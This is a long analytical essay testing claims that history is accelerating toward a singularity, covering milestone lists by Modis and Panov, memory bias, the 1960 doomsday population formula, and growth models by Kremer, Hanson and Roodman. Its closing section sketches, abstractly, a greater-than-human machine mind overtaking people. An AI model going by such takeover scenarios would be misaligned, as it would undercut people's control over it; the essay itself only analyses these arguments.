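| Modern physics, radio, cars | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The gaps between turning points shrink from 570 million years to 50 years, but each gap is between half and three-quarters of the turning point's age, so the points lie close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. If each gap is half of the time left before some end date, the rate of turning points grows hyperbolically as that date approaches.

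### Where the turning points came from

Modis first tried 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, and critics objected that the choice might be biased. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) instead uses 302 dates from thirteen sources, including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer, and groups them into 28 "canonical" milestones, starting with the Big Bang. Modis compiled the thirteenth source himself, partly because the others neglected the twentieth century. Of the other twelve, only Sagan's covered it at all, so the most recent milestones depend heavily on Modis's own judgement.

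The way Modis grouped the dates also favours the pattern he was looking for. He sorted them into time buckets that get longer further back in time, and chose their sizes so that each would hold one cluster of dates. He says the need for such buckets became obvious when he plotted the dates on ordinary graphs. But if each bucket is twice as long as the one after it and yields one milestone, the gaps between milestones will also roughly halve each time.

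Modis could not measure complexity directly, so he defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important. The complexity a milestone adds is then a constant divided by the time until the next one, so it depends only on the dates. By this measure, the milestone that includes the transistor and the structure of DNA added seven times as much complexity as the Renaissance, only because the next milestone followed after 45 years instead of 314.

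Modis then fitted two curves. On the first, complexity slightly more than doubles with each milestone, so each gap is less than half the one before. He calls this curve exponential, which it is when plotted against milestone number, as he did. Against calendar time it is hyperbolic, because gaps that keep halving add up to a finite total. On the second curve, a logistic, the gaps eventually lengthen again. The logistic fitted somewhat better, with a confidence level of 70 percent against 30, and it put the fastest change at about 1990.

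Ray Kurzweil used the same kind of chart in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) to argue for a singularity around 2045. One version combined 15 lists. Modis (2024) writes in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* that four of Kurzweil's charts present the data behind the 28 milestones, so they add little independent evidence. Kurzweil called the pattern exponential, but Korotayev shows that it is hyperbolic.

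The Russian physicist Alexander Panov made a separate list of 20 turning points, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. He first presented his results in Moscow in November 2003. He found that each interval was about 2.67 times shorter than the one before and calculated that the series would converge in 2004.

Korotayev fitted both lists with the same type of formula. If t is the year, the number of turning points per year is

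2.054/(2029 − t) for the Modis–Kurzweil list, and 1.886/(2027 − t) for Panov's.

In both formulas, the rate rises from about one turning point per billion years, two billion years ago, to about one per century around 1829. Each formula accounts for about 99.9 percent of the variation in the rate. Korotayev at first had strong doubts about how Modis and Panov had chosen and dated their events, and he took their lists seriously only after he saw how closely the two formulas matched.

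Korotayev interprets the date, 2027 or 2029, as a turn toward slower change, not as the point where progress becomes infinite. World population followed a similar curve until the early 1970s and then fell below it, and he thinks the rate of turning points has begun to do the same. Kurzweil, Modis and Korotayev drew three different forecasts from largely the same milestones.

### Equal memory for every tenfold span

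Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, suggests that the whole pattern could come from the way people remember. Individuals and societies may give the same amount of memory to each of a series of intervals that grow longer further into the past. Suppose one important event happened every year throughout history. There would be about 9 between 1 and 10 years ago, 90 between 10 and 100, and 900 between 100 and 1,000. A chronicler who keeps three from each span, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, will list events from 1,000, 464, 215, 100, 46, 22 and 10 years ago. The gaps shrink toward the present because each is about 54 percent of the older event's age.

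The rate on this chronicler's chart is 1.87 divided by the age. Korotayev's constants are 2.054 and 1.886, so even if history moved at a steady pace, an ordinary habit of memory would closely reproduce his formulas. The rate would become infinite at the chronicler's present, where the age is zero.

The close fit is also less impressive than it sounds. The gap between an event and the next one can never be longer than the first event's age, since the next event has already happened. In the Modis–Kurzweil list, the gaps range from 34 to 90 percent of the age, a factor of less than three, while the ages vary by a factor of 200 million. On a chart with that scale, almost any list with a few entries for every tenfold span would look like a straight line.

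The end date is much less certain than the fit suggests. Twenty-nine years is negligible next to the age of the Milky Way, so the date depends on the last few entries. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, refitted both lists by a different method and got 2058, plus or minus 18 years, for the first and 2016, plus or minus 3, for Panov's. Part of the difference comes from a dating error. They counted the first list's ages back from 2020, although Modis had counted from 2000, and this puts the arrival of the internet in 2015. Correcting the error moves 2058 to about 2038.

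Bellina and colleagues also argue that the singularity disappears if the formula advances one event at a time. They date the next two milestones to 2045 and 2065, which takes the series past 2058. But each gap is about a third shorter than the last, so the gaps still add up to a finite total, and the method only postpones the singularity to about 2103.

Before Schmidhuber raised the doubt about memory, he had made his own list of major developments across 40,000 years. He found that they fitted intervals that halved each time and converged around 2040. The entry for about 1400 includes the Mongol Empire, guns, the Renaissance and the Reformation, which together span about three centuries, so he had a lot of freedom to match events to dates. He told readers to be skeptical of the list because he was born in 1963 and wanted to live to see the convergence.

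The table compares the dates with the years in which their authors worked. It includes an early calculation by Sergey Grinchenko that Korotayev cites.

| Author | Year of the work | Convergence or peak |
|---|---|---|
| Grinchenko | 2001 | 1981 |
| Modis | 2002 | About 1990 |
| Panov | 2003 | 2004 |
| Schmidhuber | 2006 | About 2040 |
| Korotayev | 2018 | 2027 and 2029 |

Every date falls within 35 years of the work that proposed it, which is what we would expect if the pattern came from memory. But all five authors wrote within 17 years of one another, so a real convergence in the early twenty-first century would produce much the same table.

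### Older lists and later milestones

Lists from earlier centuries would help to settle whether the acceleration is real or comes from memory. If it is real, a chronicler in 1525 who used Panov's standards should have found turning points arriving about 270 years apart. If it comes from memory, the chronicler's list should converge on the sixteenth century. Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525 who lists printing around 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, they would shrink to zero in 1540.

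Schmidhuber invented that historian, but Henry Adams gave a real list in a letter of March 1900, with turning points in 1830, 1860 and 1890. Panov's list, made a century later, has a turning point in the 1830s and then none until 1950, so it leaves out two of Adams's three. One letter can't establish a general rule, but these omissions are what we would expect if people forget turning points as time passes.

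A second test is to compare a forecast with what later happens. The runaway curve that Modis rejected in 2002 required five more great milestones between 2009 and 2021, and Modis counts none. This is evidence against the curve only if he judged recent events by the same standard as earlier ones. Someone who favoured it might have counted the smartphone in 2007 and the gene-editing tool CRISPR in 2012, and Modis recalls a woman who told him that Facebook was as important as the internet. He would have had to state beforehand what would qualify as a milestone to make the test fair.

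The logistic curve, which Modis preferred, put the next milestone in about 2033. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as that milestone, ten years early. He then fitted the curve again to a new list of 14 human milestones, from the control of fire to AI, and forecast the next for 2050 to 2052. The same interpolation between milestones put the peak of change in 1990 in the first paper and in about 2015 in the new one, a shift of about 25 years in the 23 years between the papers.

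In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) calls the milestone method a heuristic indicator and thinks the intervals between milestones are shrinking more slowly. The most recent intervals on his latest list are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. They are shrinking less regularly than before but have not begun to lengthen, so the decline he expects is still a forecast.

### Records that do not depend on memory

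The best evidence would come from a record that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of what was important, such as energy use. A tonne of coal burned in 1840 counts the same as one burned in 1900. The *Encyclopédie de l'énergie* puts world energy use in 1840 at the equivalent of roughly 470 million tonnes of oil, and its figures show use doubling every 45 years for the rest of the century. If use had grown at that rate for the previous 2,000 years, the entire world would have used the equivalent of about 20 grams of oil in 160 BC. A single cooking fire uses more than that, so growth must have been far slower for most of the period.

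That acceleration does not depend on anyone's choice of turning points. But it does not confirm the milestone charts, because growth could have sped up once, with industrialization, and then settled at a steady rate. Bellina and colleagues find that patents in the United States have grown exponentially since about 1900, without heading toward infinity at a finite date.

Biologists can also apply one rule to a family of animals. *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009) reports curves fitted to the dates of major evolutionary events in several lineages. Events came faster over time among primates and dinosaurs, but slower among echinoderms, the group that includes starfish. Better memory of recent events would not produce a slowdown, so this kind of record can avoid that bias. The differences between lineages also suggest that evolution has no single tempo.

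The early universe is another exception. In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, Korotayev (2024) describes cosmic development as slowing over the first few billion years after the Big Bang. Atomic nuclei formed within minutes, atoms after about 380,000 years, and stars much later. Modis's 2002 list has one entry for the Big Bang and its "associated processes". If he had listed these steps separately, his chart would have begun with gaps that grew longer.

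### Whether independent lists settle it

Defenders of the charts reply that independent lists give the same curve. Korotayev found that Modis and Panov had worked without knowing of each other and shared no sources. Modis used works in English, while 27 of Panov's 30 sources were in Russian, originally or in translation. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from either man's personal taste.

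Different sources can still share a bias. Schmidhuber made this objection to Kurzweil's historians, who were all his contemporaries, and it applies equally to Modis and Panov. Both looked back from about the year 2000, so they could agree about which events seem most important even if their methods differed.

The differences between their lists make the problem worse. For the period from 400 million to 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten turning points and Panov seven, and few of them match closely. Korotayev reasonably takes this as proof that the lists are independent. But if quite different events produce the same curve, the curve probably reflects how people space their choices more than the events themselves.

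Modis's newer list is harder to call independent. Of its 128 source dates, 25 came from ChatGPT, which was trained on what people had already written, although Modis checked and edited those dates. Two Nobel laureates and two other scientists each suggested only one or two additions, after seeing the list.

Korotayev offers one more check, by Alexey Fomin, who found that world population grew by a factor of roughly 2.8 between each of Panov's human turning points and the next. The check uses something people can count, but it tests only the spacing of the dates. On a hyperbolic curve, population triples whenever the time left before the singularity falls to a third, so any dates with the right spacing would pass, including dates that a chronicler had picked from memory.

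Modis has taken the objection about memory more seriously than most. He repeats a passage he published in 2012, over the editor's vehement objections, conceding that forgetting "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern". He answers that the greatest milestones are likely to be remembered, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six since the Renaissance, too short a period for people to have forgotten anything of that rank. This is plausible for the printing press, but the six range in age from about 500 years to a few, which leaves ample time for forgetting to affect the pattern. Adams's turning points of 1860 and 1890 were missing from Panov's list little more than a century later.

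### Koselleck on the experience of acceleration

The German historian Reinhart Koselleck asked when and why people began to feel that history was speeding up. In *Futures Past* (1979), he compared what people in different periods had lived through, which he called their space of experience, with what they expected, their horizon of expectation. A peasant who farmed as his grandparents had could expect his children to do the same. Koselleck argued that from the later eighteenth century, Europeans increasingly expected a future unlike anything they had known and came to experience their own time as accelerating.

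The shortening of time had an older and different meaning in the Gospels, where God shortens the last days for the sake of the elect. Koselleck cites Martin Luther, who thought that almost a century's worth of events had crowded into a single decade and took this as a sign that the Last Judgment was near. Koselleck contrasts him with Robespierre, who told the French in 1793 that it was their duty to hasten the Revolution. Robespierre expected people, rather than God, to speed up history and arrive at freedom and happiness.

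Robespierre spoke more than thirty years before the first steam railways carried passengers, so people could feel that history was accelerating before they had faster machines. If Koselleck is right, such reports are poor measures of the speed of events, because they also depend on what people had expected. But the change in expectations was itself a real historical event, close to what Hartmut Rosa later called the acceleration of social change. On Koselleck's account, someone who expects a new phone every two years may feel less acceleration than a villager seeing a railway for the first time, even if technology is now improving faster.

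## Which growth curve does the record support?

World population, like energy use, is a record that does not depend on anyone's choice of turning points. The figures are best from the 1950s on, when censuses began to cover most of the world. The 1960 formula of Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues can be tested directly against them, because it gives a population for every year up to November 2026.

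### On schedule until the 1990s

The formula stayed accurate for longer than its critics expected. In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted in *Science* that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", as Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) recounts. In 1975 the mathematician James Serrin reported in the same journal that the doomsday prediction was on target. Umpleby checked again in 1987, in a note called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

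The table compares the formula with the years when world population passed each billion. WORLD's *Wrong again* gives the dates up to 1999, and the last two come from the United Nations.

| Population | Year the world passed it | Year on the 1960 formula | Infinity date implied by the latest billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1927 | 1933 | 2050 |
| 3 billion | 1960 | 1965 | 2026 |
| 4 billion | 1974 | 1980 | 2016 |
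| 5 billion | 1987 | 1990 | 2039 |
| 6 billion | 1999 | 1996 | 2059 |
| 7 billion | 2011 | 2000 | 2083 |
| 8 billion | 2022 | 2004 | 2099 |

The last column assumes the simplest hyperbola, on which population is inversely proportional to the time left before it becomes infinite. When population reaches n + 1 billion, the time left is n times as long as the growth from n billion took. Growth from two to three billion took 33 years, so 66 years remained in 1960. This gives 2026, the same year as the famous forecast, from only two almanac dates.

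If population had stayed on one hyperbola, every row would show the same year. Instead, the date moved earlier, to 2016, when growth was fastest, and then moved later by 83 years between 1974 and 2022.

This change did not show in the totals for a while. Between 1960 and 1974 population grew by about 2.1 percent a year, compared with 1.7 percent on the formula, and by 1974 it was 12 percent above the curve. Between 1974 and 1987 it grew by only 1.7 percent a year, while the formula required 2.2, but in 1987 it was still 6 percent above the curve. Umpleby's title was therefore accurate, even though growth had already fallen behind the formula.

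Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the historian Alan MacEachern, who says the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993, halfway to doomsday. The formula and the actual population did cross at about that time, at roughly 5.6 billion. The formula then gave 7.0 billion for 2000, compared with an actual population of 6.1 billion, and about 27 billion for the start of 2020, compared with 7.8 billion. It gave 205 billion for the first day of 2026. The world had about 8.3 billion people on 13 November, when the formula's value became infinite.

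An error of 15 percent after forty years is respectable for a population forecast. In 1945 Frank Notestein, a leading American demographer, predicted a world population of 3.3 billion in 2000, little more than half the true figure. The doomsday formula failed badly only in its last quarter-century, when it required growth rates that no human population could sustain.

World population has since grown more slowly than even a steady exponential. Keyfitz (1977), in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, calculated that the population, then passing 4 billion, would reach about 15 billion by 2050 if it kept growing at the same rate. At that rate, it would have been close to 10 billion in 2026.

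### When larger numbers stopped bringing faster growth

The 1960 formula assumes that the percentage growth rate rises with the number of people. Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026), in *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity*, tested this by comparing each year's growth rate with that year's population from 1800 to 2023. Until 1949, each extra billion people was associated with a growth rate about 0.4 percentage points higher. They found no clear relationship for the 1950s. From 1962 onward, each extra billion was associated with a rate about 0.24 points lower. The growth rate peaked in 1962–63, about two years after the doomsday paper came out.

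Before 1950, the relationship between population and its growth rate roughly fits a hyperbola. If that pattern had continued, population would have reached infinity sometime between about 2036 and 2070. The relationship since 1962 fits a logistic curve and is much tighter. Population accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the growth rate in this later period, compared with 49 percent before 1950.

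Bradshaw and colleagues extend the later line to zero growth and get a maximum population of 11.7 to 12.4 billion between 2067 and 2076. The dates are doubtful, because growth on such a line slows as population nears the maximum, which it never quite reaches. Starting from 8.1 billion in 2023, the same line gives only about 10.7 billion in 2070.

The tight fit also doesn't show that a larger population caused the slowdown. Since 1962 population has risen every year and its growth rate has mostly fallen, so anything else that rose steadily, such as years of schooling, might fit nearly as well. The data before 1950 are weak for another reason, which is that most of the yearly figures are interpolated between scattered estimates.

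The more informative regional figures show that population growth began to slow around 1960 in Europe, North America, Latin America and eastern Asia, but only around 2010 in sub-Saharan Africa. Life expectancy rose during the slowdown, so fewer births caused it rather than more deaths. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the world had run out of food or room.

The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation, though von Foerster and his colleagues had called for smaller families. According to Shendruk, the birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. Some governments, most notably China's, used coercion, but much of the decline came from couples' own decisions. Population is still growing because death rates have fallen too, and because earlier growth left the world with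 many young adults.

### How exceptional was the hyperbola?

In October 2026 the economist Javier Birchenall looked back at the doomsday equation in *Science* and called its failure "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances" (quoted on Slashdot). One could object that the formula fitted two thousand years of estimates, which seems too long a period to be exceptional.

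*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko 2025) gives a reason to side with Birchenall. Yakovenko plotted one divided by the population against time, which turns a simple hyperbola into a straight line that falls to zero. Using current population estimates going back to 10,000 BC, he found that the steep line heading for zero in the twenty-first century began only around 1700. Population growth had accelerated before then, but so slowly that the curve would have reached infinity in about 3130. If that earlier growth had continued, the world would now have about 0.8 billion people.

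Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to industry and fossil fuels. On this account, the 1960 paper mistakenly presents about three centuries of exceptional circumstances as a rule that covered two millennia.

He is less convincing about how the hyperbolic growth ended. He says population departed from the hyperbola in 2000, but his pure hyperbola gives 8.5 billion people for that year, over 2 billion too many, so the departure must have begun decades earlier. He then replaces the hyperbola's infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The world seems to have passed that figure already, although the World Bank series he used runs slightly below the United Nations' estimates.

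Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, also find a change of regime, around 1970. For the half-century before it, they compare two curves that agree fairly well. One grows faster than an exponential but stays finite at every date, while the other could reach infinity as early as 2053. A good fit over fifty years therefore isn't enough to establish whether a curve has a finite-time singularity, even when the data come largely from modern censuses.

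### Kremer's loop

Curve-fitting cannot explain why larger populations once grew faster, but the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Discovering an idea takes the same effort whether ten people use it or ten million. If everyone has the same small chance of making a discovery, a larger population will make more discoveries, and all its members can use them.

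Suppose that output Y depends on technology A and the number of people N. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before:

Y = A · N^α, where α is between 0 and 1.

Kremer followed Malthus in assuming that people multiply until output per person falls to a subsistence level, s. Setting Y/N equal to s gives the population that a given technology can support:

N = (A/s)^(1/(1 − α)).

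If α is one-half, for example, doubling A allows the land to support four times as many people. Finally, technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of potential inventors:

(dA/dt)/A = gN.

Putting the last two equations together gives

dN/dt = [g/(1 − α)] · N².

This hyperbola, in which population goes to infinity, has the same form as the 1960 equation with k equal to 1. Here, though, the growth comes from two assumptions that others can test separately, that more people produce more ideas and that higher output leads to a larger population.

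Kremer compared his model with estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990 and found that the growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to population for most of that time. The early estimates are the weak point because there were no prehistoric population counts. Modern scholars had to derive these numbers, including his figure of 125,000 people for a million years ago, from assumptions about how many people a given way of life could support.

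His other test relied less on these totals. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the largest of these regions should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans reconnected them. Kremer used population density around 1500 as a measure of technology because, in his model, better technology supports more people on the same land.

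The Old World had almost 5 people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.33 and Australia about 0.025. Tasmanians had fewer kinds of tools than mainland Australians, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The regions rank in order of size, as Kremer predicted.

But the test has only five cases, and they differ in much more than size. The Old World also had more large animals that people could domesticate, for instance. Some of the figures are uncertain. Kremer's range for Tasmania's population density runs from below Australia's to above it, and he put the population of the Americas at only 14 million, while many scholars think it was 50 million or more. A higher figure would narrow the gap with the Old World without changing the ranking.

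### Why the loop broke

The loop in Kremer's model requires people to turn extra output into extra children. For most of history they seem to have done so, and a better plough or crop eventually meant more farmers who were about as poor as before. But people can have only so many children, while the model's growth rate keeps rising. At some point output must grow faster than population can, and incomes rise.

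Kremer recognized that people may have fewer children as they become richer. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, describes an explanation by the economist Oded Galor. When technology changes quickly, education pays better, so parents gain more by raising a few well-educated children than by raising many who will work the land. Worldwide, women had about five children each in the early 1960s and now have a little over two. Acceleration undermines itself in Galor's account, as in Gunther Stent's, but the cause is the value of schooling rather than a loss of ambition.

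The other half of the loop can continue. If population levels off, gN in Kremer's equation becomes constant, and technology grows exponentially. If population falls, technology still grows, but more slowly. Better education could offset some of this slowdown by making each person more likely to discover something, and Naudé's version of the model includes education for that reason. But a society can't keep doubling the years its children spend at school.

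### What long-run output shows

Population stopped following a hyperbola in the twentieth century, but world output could still be following one, since each person now produces more. Output is harder to measure than population. Most estimates of world output before about 1800 multiply a rough population figure by a rough guess at income per person, so they largely repeat the population series and can't independently confirm it.

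In their 2001 paper, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted hyperbolic curves to both series over the past two thousand years. They found that both were compatible with a singularity in 2052, plus or minus ten years. They also showed mathematically that population, capital and technology can reach infinity together even if none of them would do so alone. They read the date as a sign of an abrupt change to a new regime, not of an infinite economy. They suggested that this transition had already begun, citing the peak in population growth, which they placed in 1970.

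The data only loosely constrain their end date. According to Yakovenko, they tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 and could fit the population data to each by adjusting the exponent, from 0.88 to 1.14. Their interpretation is also hard to refute, because output staying on the curve would have supported the singularity, and they treat a departure from the curve as the start of the predicted change.

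Robin Hanson instead found, in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), that estimates of world product over two million years fitted three eras of steady growth. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and would eventually double every 6.3 years under industry. The world economy has never grown that fast for long, because in his model industry had not finished taking over from farming.

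Growth is exponential within each of Hanson's eras. The growth rate jumps when one era gives way to the next, by a factor of 246 in the first transition and 144 in the second. If a third transition resembled these, the economy would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested that growth this fast might begin within a century.

Two transitions are very weak evidence for a third. The number of eras is also unclear, because Hanson found that a sum of four exponentials fitted the data well too. And he relied on estimates by the economist Bradford DeLong, who had inferred early incomes partly from the speed of population growth.

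In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman added random shocks to the hyperbolic growth equation and let their effects accumulate. Earlier hyperbolic models usually treat every departure from a smooth curve as an error, but a plague or a war changes what follows. If a plague kills a third of a population, fewer people are left to invent things, and the next century starts from a lower level.

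This allowed him to simulate many possible histories and ask how surprising the real one was. He fitted the model to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In nearly all of his simulated futures, output eventually reached infinity, half of the time by 2047. He took this as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources to the model, the simulated economy could collapse as well as explode.

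Roodman's own checks showed that the model's main weakness was its predictions from earlier data, which were considerably too low for the Industrial Revolution and too high for recent decades. World output grew by about 5 percent a year in the 1960s and about 3 percent in the 2010s. Random shocks could explain both errors, but so could changes in the rule governing growth, such as the shift to smaller families. Roodman's basic equation leaves out that shift and assumes that growth will keep speeding up as the economy gets bigger, as it did in the past.

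### A smooth curve or a few steps

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that the early data are too poor to show that growth was hyperbolic. He accepted that growth has been much faster since the Industrial Revolution, but the growth rate may have jumped once with farming and again with industry, and stayed fairly steady in between. If growth had been hyperbolic, its rate would have risen gradually throughout the farming era as the population grew.

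The two theories are hard to tell apart in the first millennium AD. The 1960 formula gives average population growth of 0.07 percent a year over those thousand years, and Hanson's farming era has output growing by 0.08 percent. Based on the later population estimates that Rein Taagepera collected, actual growth could have been anywhere from slightly negative to 0.06 percent a year. That range is several times wider than the difference between the theories, and its upper end is just below both predictions.

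A defender of the hyperbola can reasonably reply that Roodman's model allows for shocks like one bad millennium of plagues and collapsing empires. But the more a model allows departures from its trend, the less the early record can confirm it. Better estimates of modern output can show how fast growth rose after 1700, but they won't settle this question, because the two theories disagree mainly about what happened before then.

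The disagreement affects what we should expect next. If one feedback loop drove growth all along, knowing why it stopped would tell us what could restart it. If history had only two jumps, each might have had its own causes, and we could not use the curve or the dates of past jumps to predict when another would come.

### Could the trend resume?

In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, Alexander (2019) accepted the single loop and asked what had happened to it. He noted that the world economy's doubling time had been shrinking for most of history, on a trend that pointed to a singularity in the early twenty-first century, but stopped shrinking around 1960. He argued that technology had depended on a growing supply of people, and that population left its hyperbolic path at about the same time.

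He also reported a suggestion by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the Industrial Revolution may not have broken the trend in total output. On this view, output stayed on its old hyperbola, but population could no longer grow fast enough to absorb the gains, so incomes rose. Alexander found the idea provocative but admitted that it depended on judging heavily transformed graphs by eye. It also conflicts with Yakovenko's finding that population growth accelerated sharply around 1700, and with Roodman's finding that growth during the Industrial Revolution was unlikely under his model.

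The timing is a problem for Alexander's explanation. A child whom parents decided not to have in 1965 would not have become a researcher until about 1990, so slower population growth can't have reduced the supply of inventors in the 1960s or 1970s, when the economy's acceleration stopped. Derek de Solla Price had shown that the number of scientists was growing much faster than population. Alexander acknowledged that a rising share of people were becoming researchers and that discoveries might be getting harder to make. If so, that difficulty may have mattered more than the number of researchers.

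Alexander thought AI could restore the feedback loop. Factories and tractors let a society produce more without more people, but "tractors can't invent things", so the extra output did not bring extra inventors. If machines can do research, a society can spend its output on more machine researchers without waiting twenty years for children to grow up. Their research raises output, which pays for more machines. He thought this could work even if the machines were not much smarter than people, as long as money could keep buying more of their research.

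Whether growth would then be hyperbolic depends on how quickly discoveries get harder. Suppose output is proportional to technology and a fixed share of it pays for machine researchers. When technology doubles, the number of researchers doubles too. If the next 1 percent improvement is then less than twice as hard to find as before, technology's percentage growth rate rises, and growth is hyperbolic again. If it is exactly twice as hard, growth is exponential. If it is more than twice as hard, the growth rate falls, even though machines do all the research.

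## When does faster change imply a break in history?

If machines restart the feedback loop and output begins to grow hyperbolically again, that would not by itself be a break in history, because growth that accelerates according to a law follows the same rule throughout. An argument from faster growth to a break needs a further premise, and writers on acceleration have made five different arguments of this kind.

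| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The formula diverges (Adams, von Foerster) | Growth follows a rule that gives infinity on some date. Nothing real is infinite. | The rule must fail by that date. |
| Adaptation fails (Toffler) | People can absorb only so much change at once. The rate of change keeps rising. | People break down when the rate passes their limit. |
| The planet is too small (von Neumann) | Expansion into new territory relieves the tensions that faster technology creates. The Earth has a fixed size. | Once technology spans the globe, the tensions have no outlet. |
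| Forecasting fails (Vinge's novelists) | Careful extrapolation soon leads to minds greater than ours. People cannot foresee what such minds will do. | Forecasts fail beyond that point. |
| A new kind of mind takes over (Good, Vinge) | Technology will produce a greater-than-human mind. Such a mind can out-invent people and design better minds. | It replaces people as the driver of progress, and the old rules lapse. |

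### A formula that runs to infinity

The argument that history breaks where a formula diverges depends entirely on a law of acceleration, and that law's curve must reach infinity at a finite date. Adams's numbers stay finite, so only the 1960 population equation meets this requirement.

Even there, the infinity shows only that the rule must fail by a certain date, and it can fail without a sudden change. Suppose population had followed the formula until 1977, when it was growing by 2 percent a year, and had then kept growing at that rate. It would have reached about 10 billion by 13 November 2026, the date on which the formula makes it infinite, with no break in the trend that day.

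Sandberg describes a 1979 model by Rein Taagepera in which population, technology and non-renewable resources affect one another. Growth is hyperbolic at first, and nobody could predict from the early curve which of several outcomes will follow. If resources run short first, population levels off and probably declines. If people learn to recycle in time, hyperbolic growth continues for a while. If the population becomes very large while resources remain, growth becomes doubly exponential.

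The argument's premise no longer holds if the data stop following the curve, as world population did. This also counts against Johansen and Sornette's view that a singularity signals an abrupt change of regime, because the slowdown began more than sixty years before the formula's date for the singularity and took decades.

### Limits in people and on the planet

The growth curve Toffler's argument requires depends on what exhausts people. If it is the number of new things they meet each year, any growth whose yearly gains rise without limit will eventually overwhelm them. If it is the share of familiar things that change each year, exponential growth brings them no closer to their limit, because its percentage rate is constant. Only faster-than-exponential growth would bring them closer. On a logistic curve, the yearly number of new things peaks at the midpoint and then falls, so people might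 have a few bad decades and then recover.

Overload doesn't require a law of acceleration either. A foreign conquest can change a village's life more in a year than technology did in the previous century.

Overload might not lead to a break, because exhausted people put off moving house, learning new software or changing jobs, which slows change again. The amount of change people can handle would then limit how fast change could go, unless it stopped depending on their willingness to adopt it, for example because machines were both inventing things and putting them to use.

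Evidence against Toffler would be that the people most exposed to change stay at least as healthy as others of the same wealth.

Von Neumann's argument depends only on growth reaching a threshold. Steady growth can do this, and acceleration only makes it happen sooner. If the range of weapons had increased by 200 kilometres every year, they could have hit any point on Earth after a century.

Von Neumann's conclusion implies a real break in history, since expansion, which had relieved tensions for two centuries, would stop working. But the conclusion would not hold if nations learned to manage those tensions without expanding. He expected the crisis to grow until 1980, and more than four decades after that date nobody has fought a nuclear war. This is some evidence that governments can adapt to having no room left to expand, though they may also have been lucky.

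### When forecasters meet a wall

Faster change alone shortens the period forecasters can predict, but it doesn't make prediction impossible. Suppose a forecaster can see two doublings ahead. On an exponential with a ten-year doubling time, she can always see 20 years ahead. On a simple hyperbola, two doublings always take three-quarters of the time left before the singularity, so she can see 30 years ahead when 40 remain and three years ahead when four remain.

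Vinge's novelists had a different problem. Their stories soon had to include minds they could not imagine. The speed of change hardly affects this problem. Even if a greater-than-human mind took 500 years to build, a novelist writing about the year after its arrival would have the same difficulty.

Even if the novelists were right that they could not see past a certain date, it would not follow that the rules of history change there. Nobody can forecast the weather six weeks ahead, but it will almost certainly be ordinary weather. Conversely, an abrupt change can be predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature.

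In principle, people could test the claim about foresight by writing down detailed predictions about a world with greater-than-human minds and checking them after such minds arrive. If those predictions did no worse than earlier forecasts over the same number of years, the claim would be false.

### A mind that takes over

The argument from a new kind of mind could succeed even if history had never accelerated. Sandberg describes a model he calls a linear takeover, based on a sketch by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount each year. If all people score between 95 and 105 on some scale, and machines start at zero and gain one point a year, the best machine scores below every person for 95 years. Ten years later it matches the highest-scoring person, and a year after that it surpasses everyone.

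People living through steady progress might well report a sudden leap. In Yudkowsky's sketch, we notice differences in ability near our own level far more than differences well below it, so steady progress looks like no progress until late in the process. Sandberg also quotes Vinge's remark that "Yes, but only briefly" is probably the best answer to whether computers will ever be as smart as people.

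In Vinge's version of the argument, acceleration affects only the predicted date. If computers had improved by 10 percent a year instead of doubling every 18 months, closing a thousandfold gap with the brain would have taken about 72 years instead of 15.

Even if engineers could build such a mind, predicting that they will requires another premise, about competition. Vinge wrote in 1993 that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government were deadly afraid of it. He thought each advance in automation gave such an economic and military advantage that banning it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

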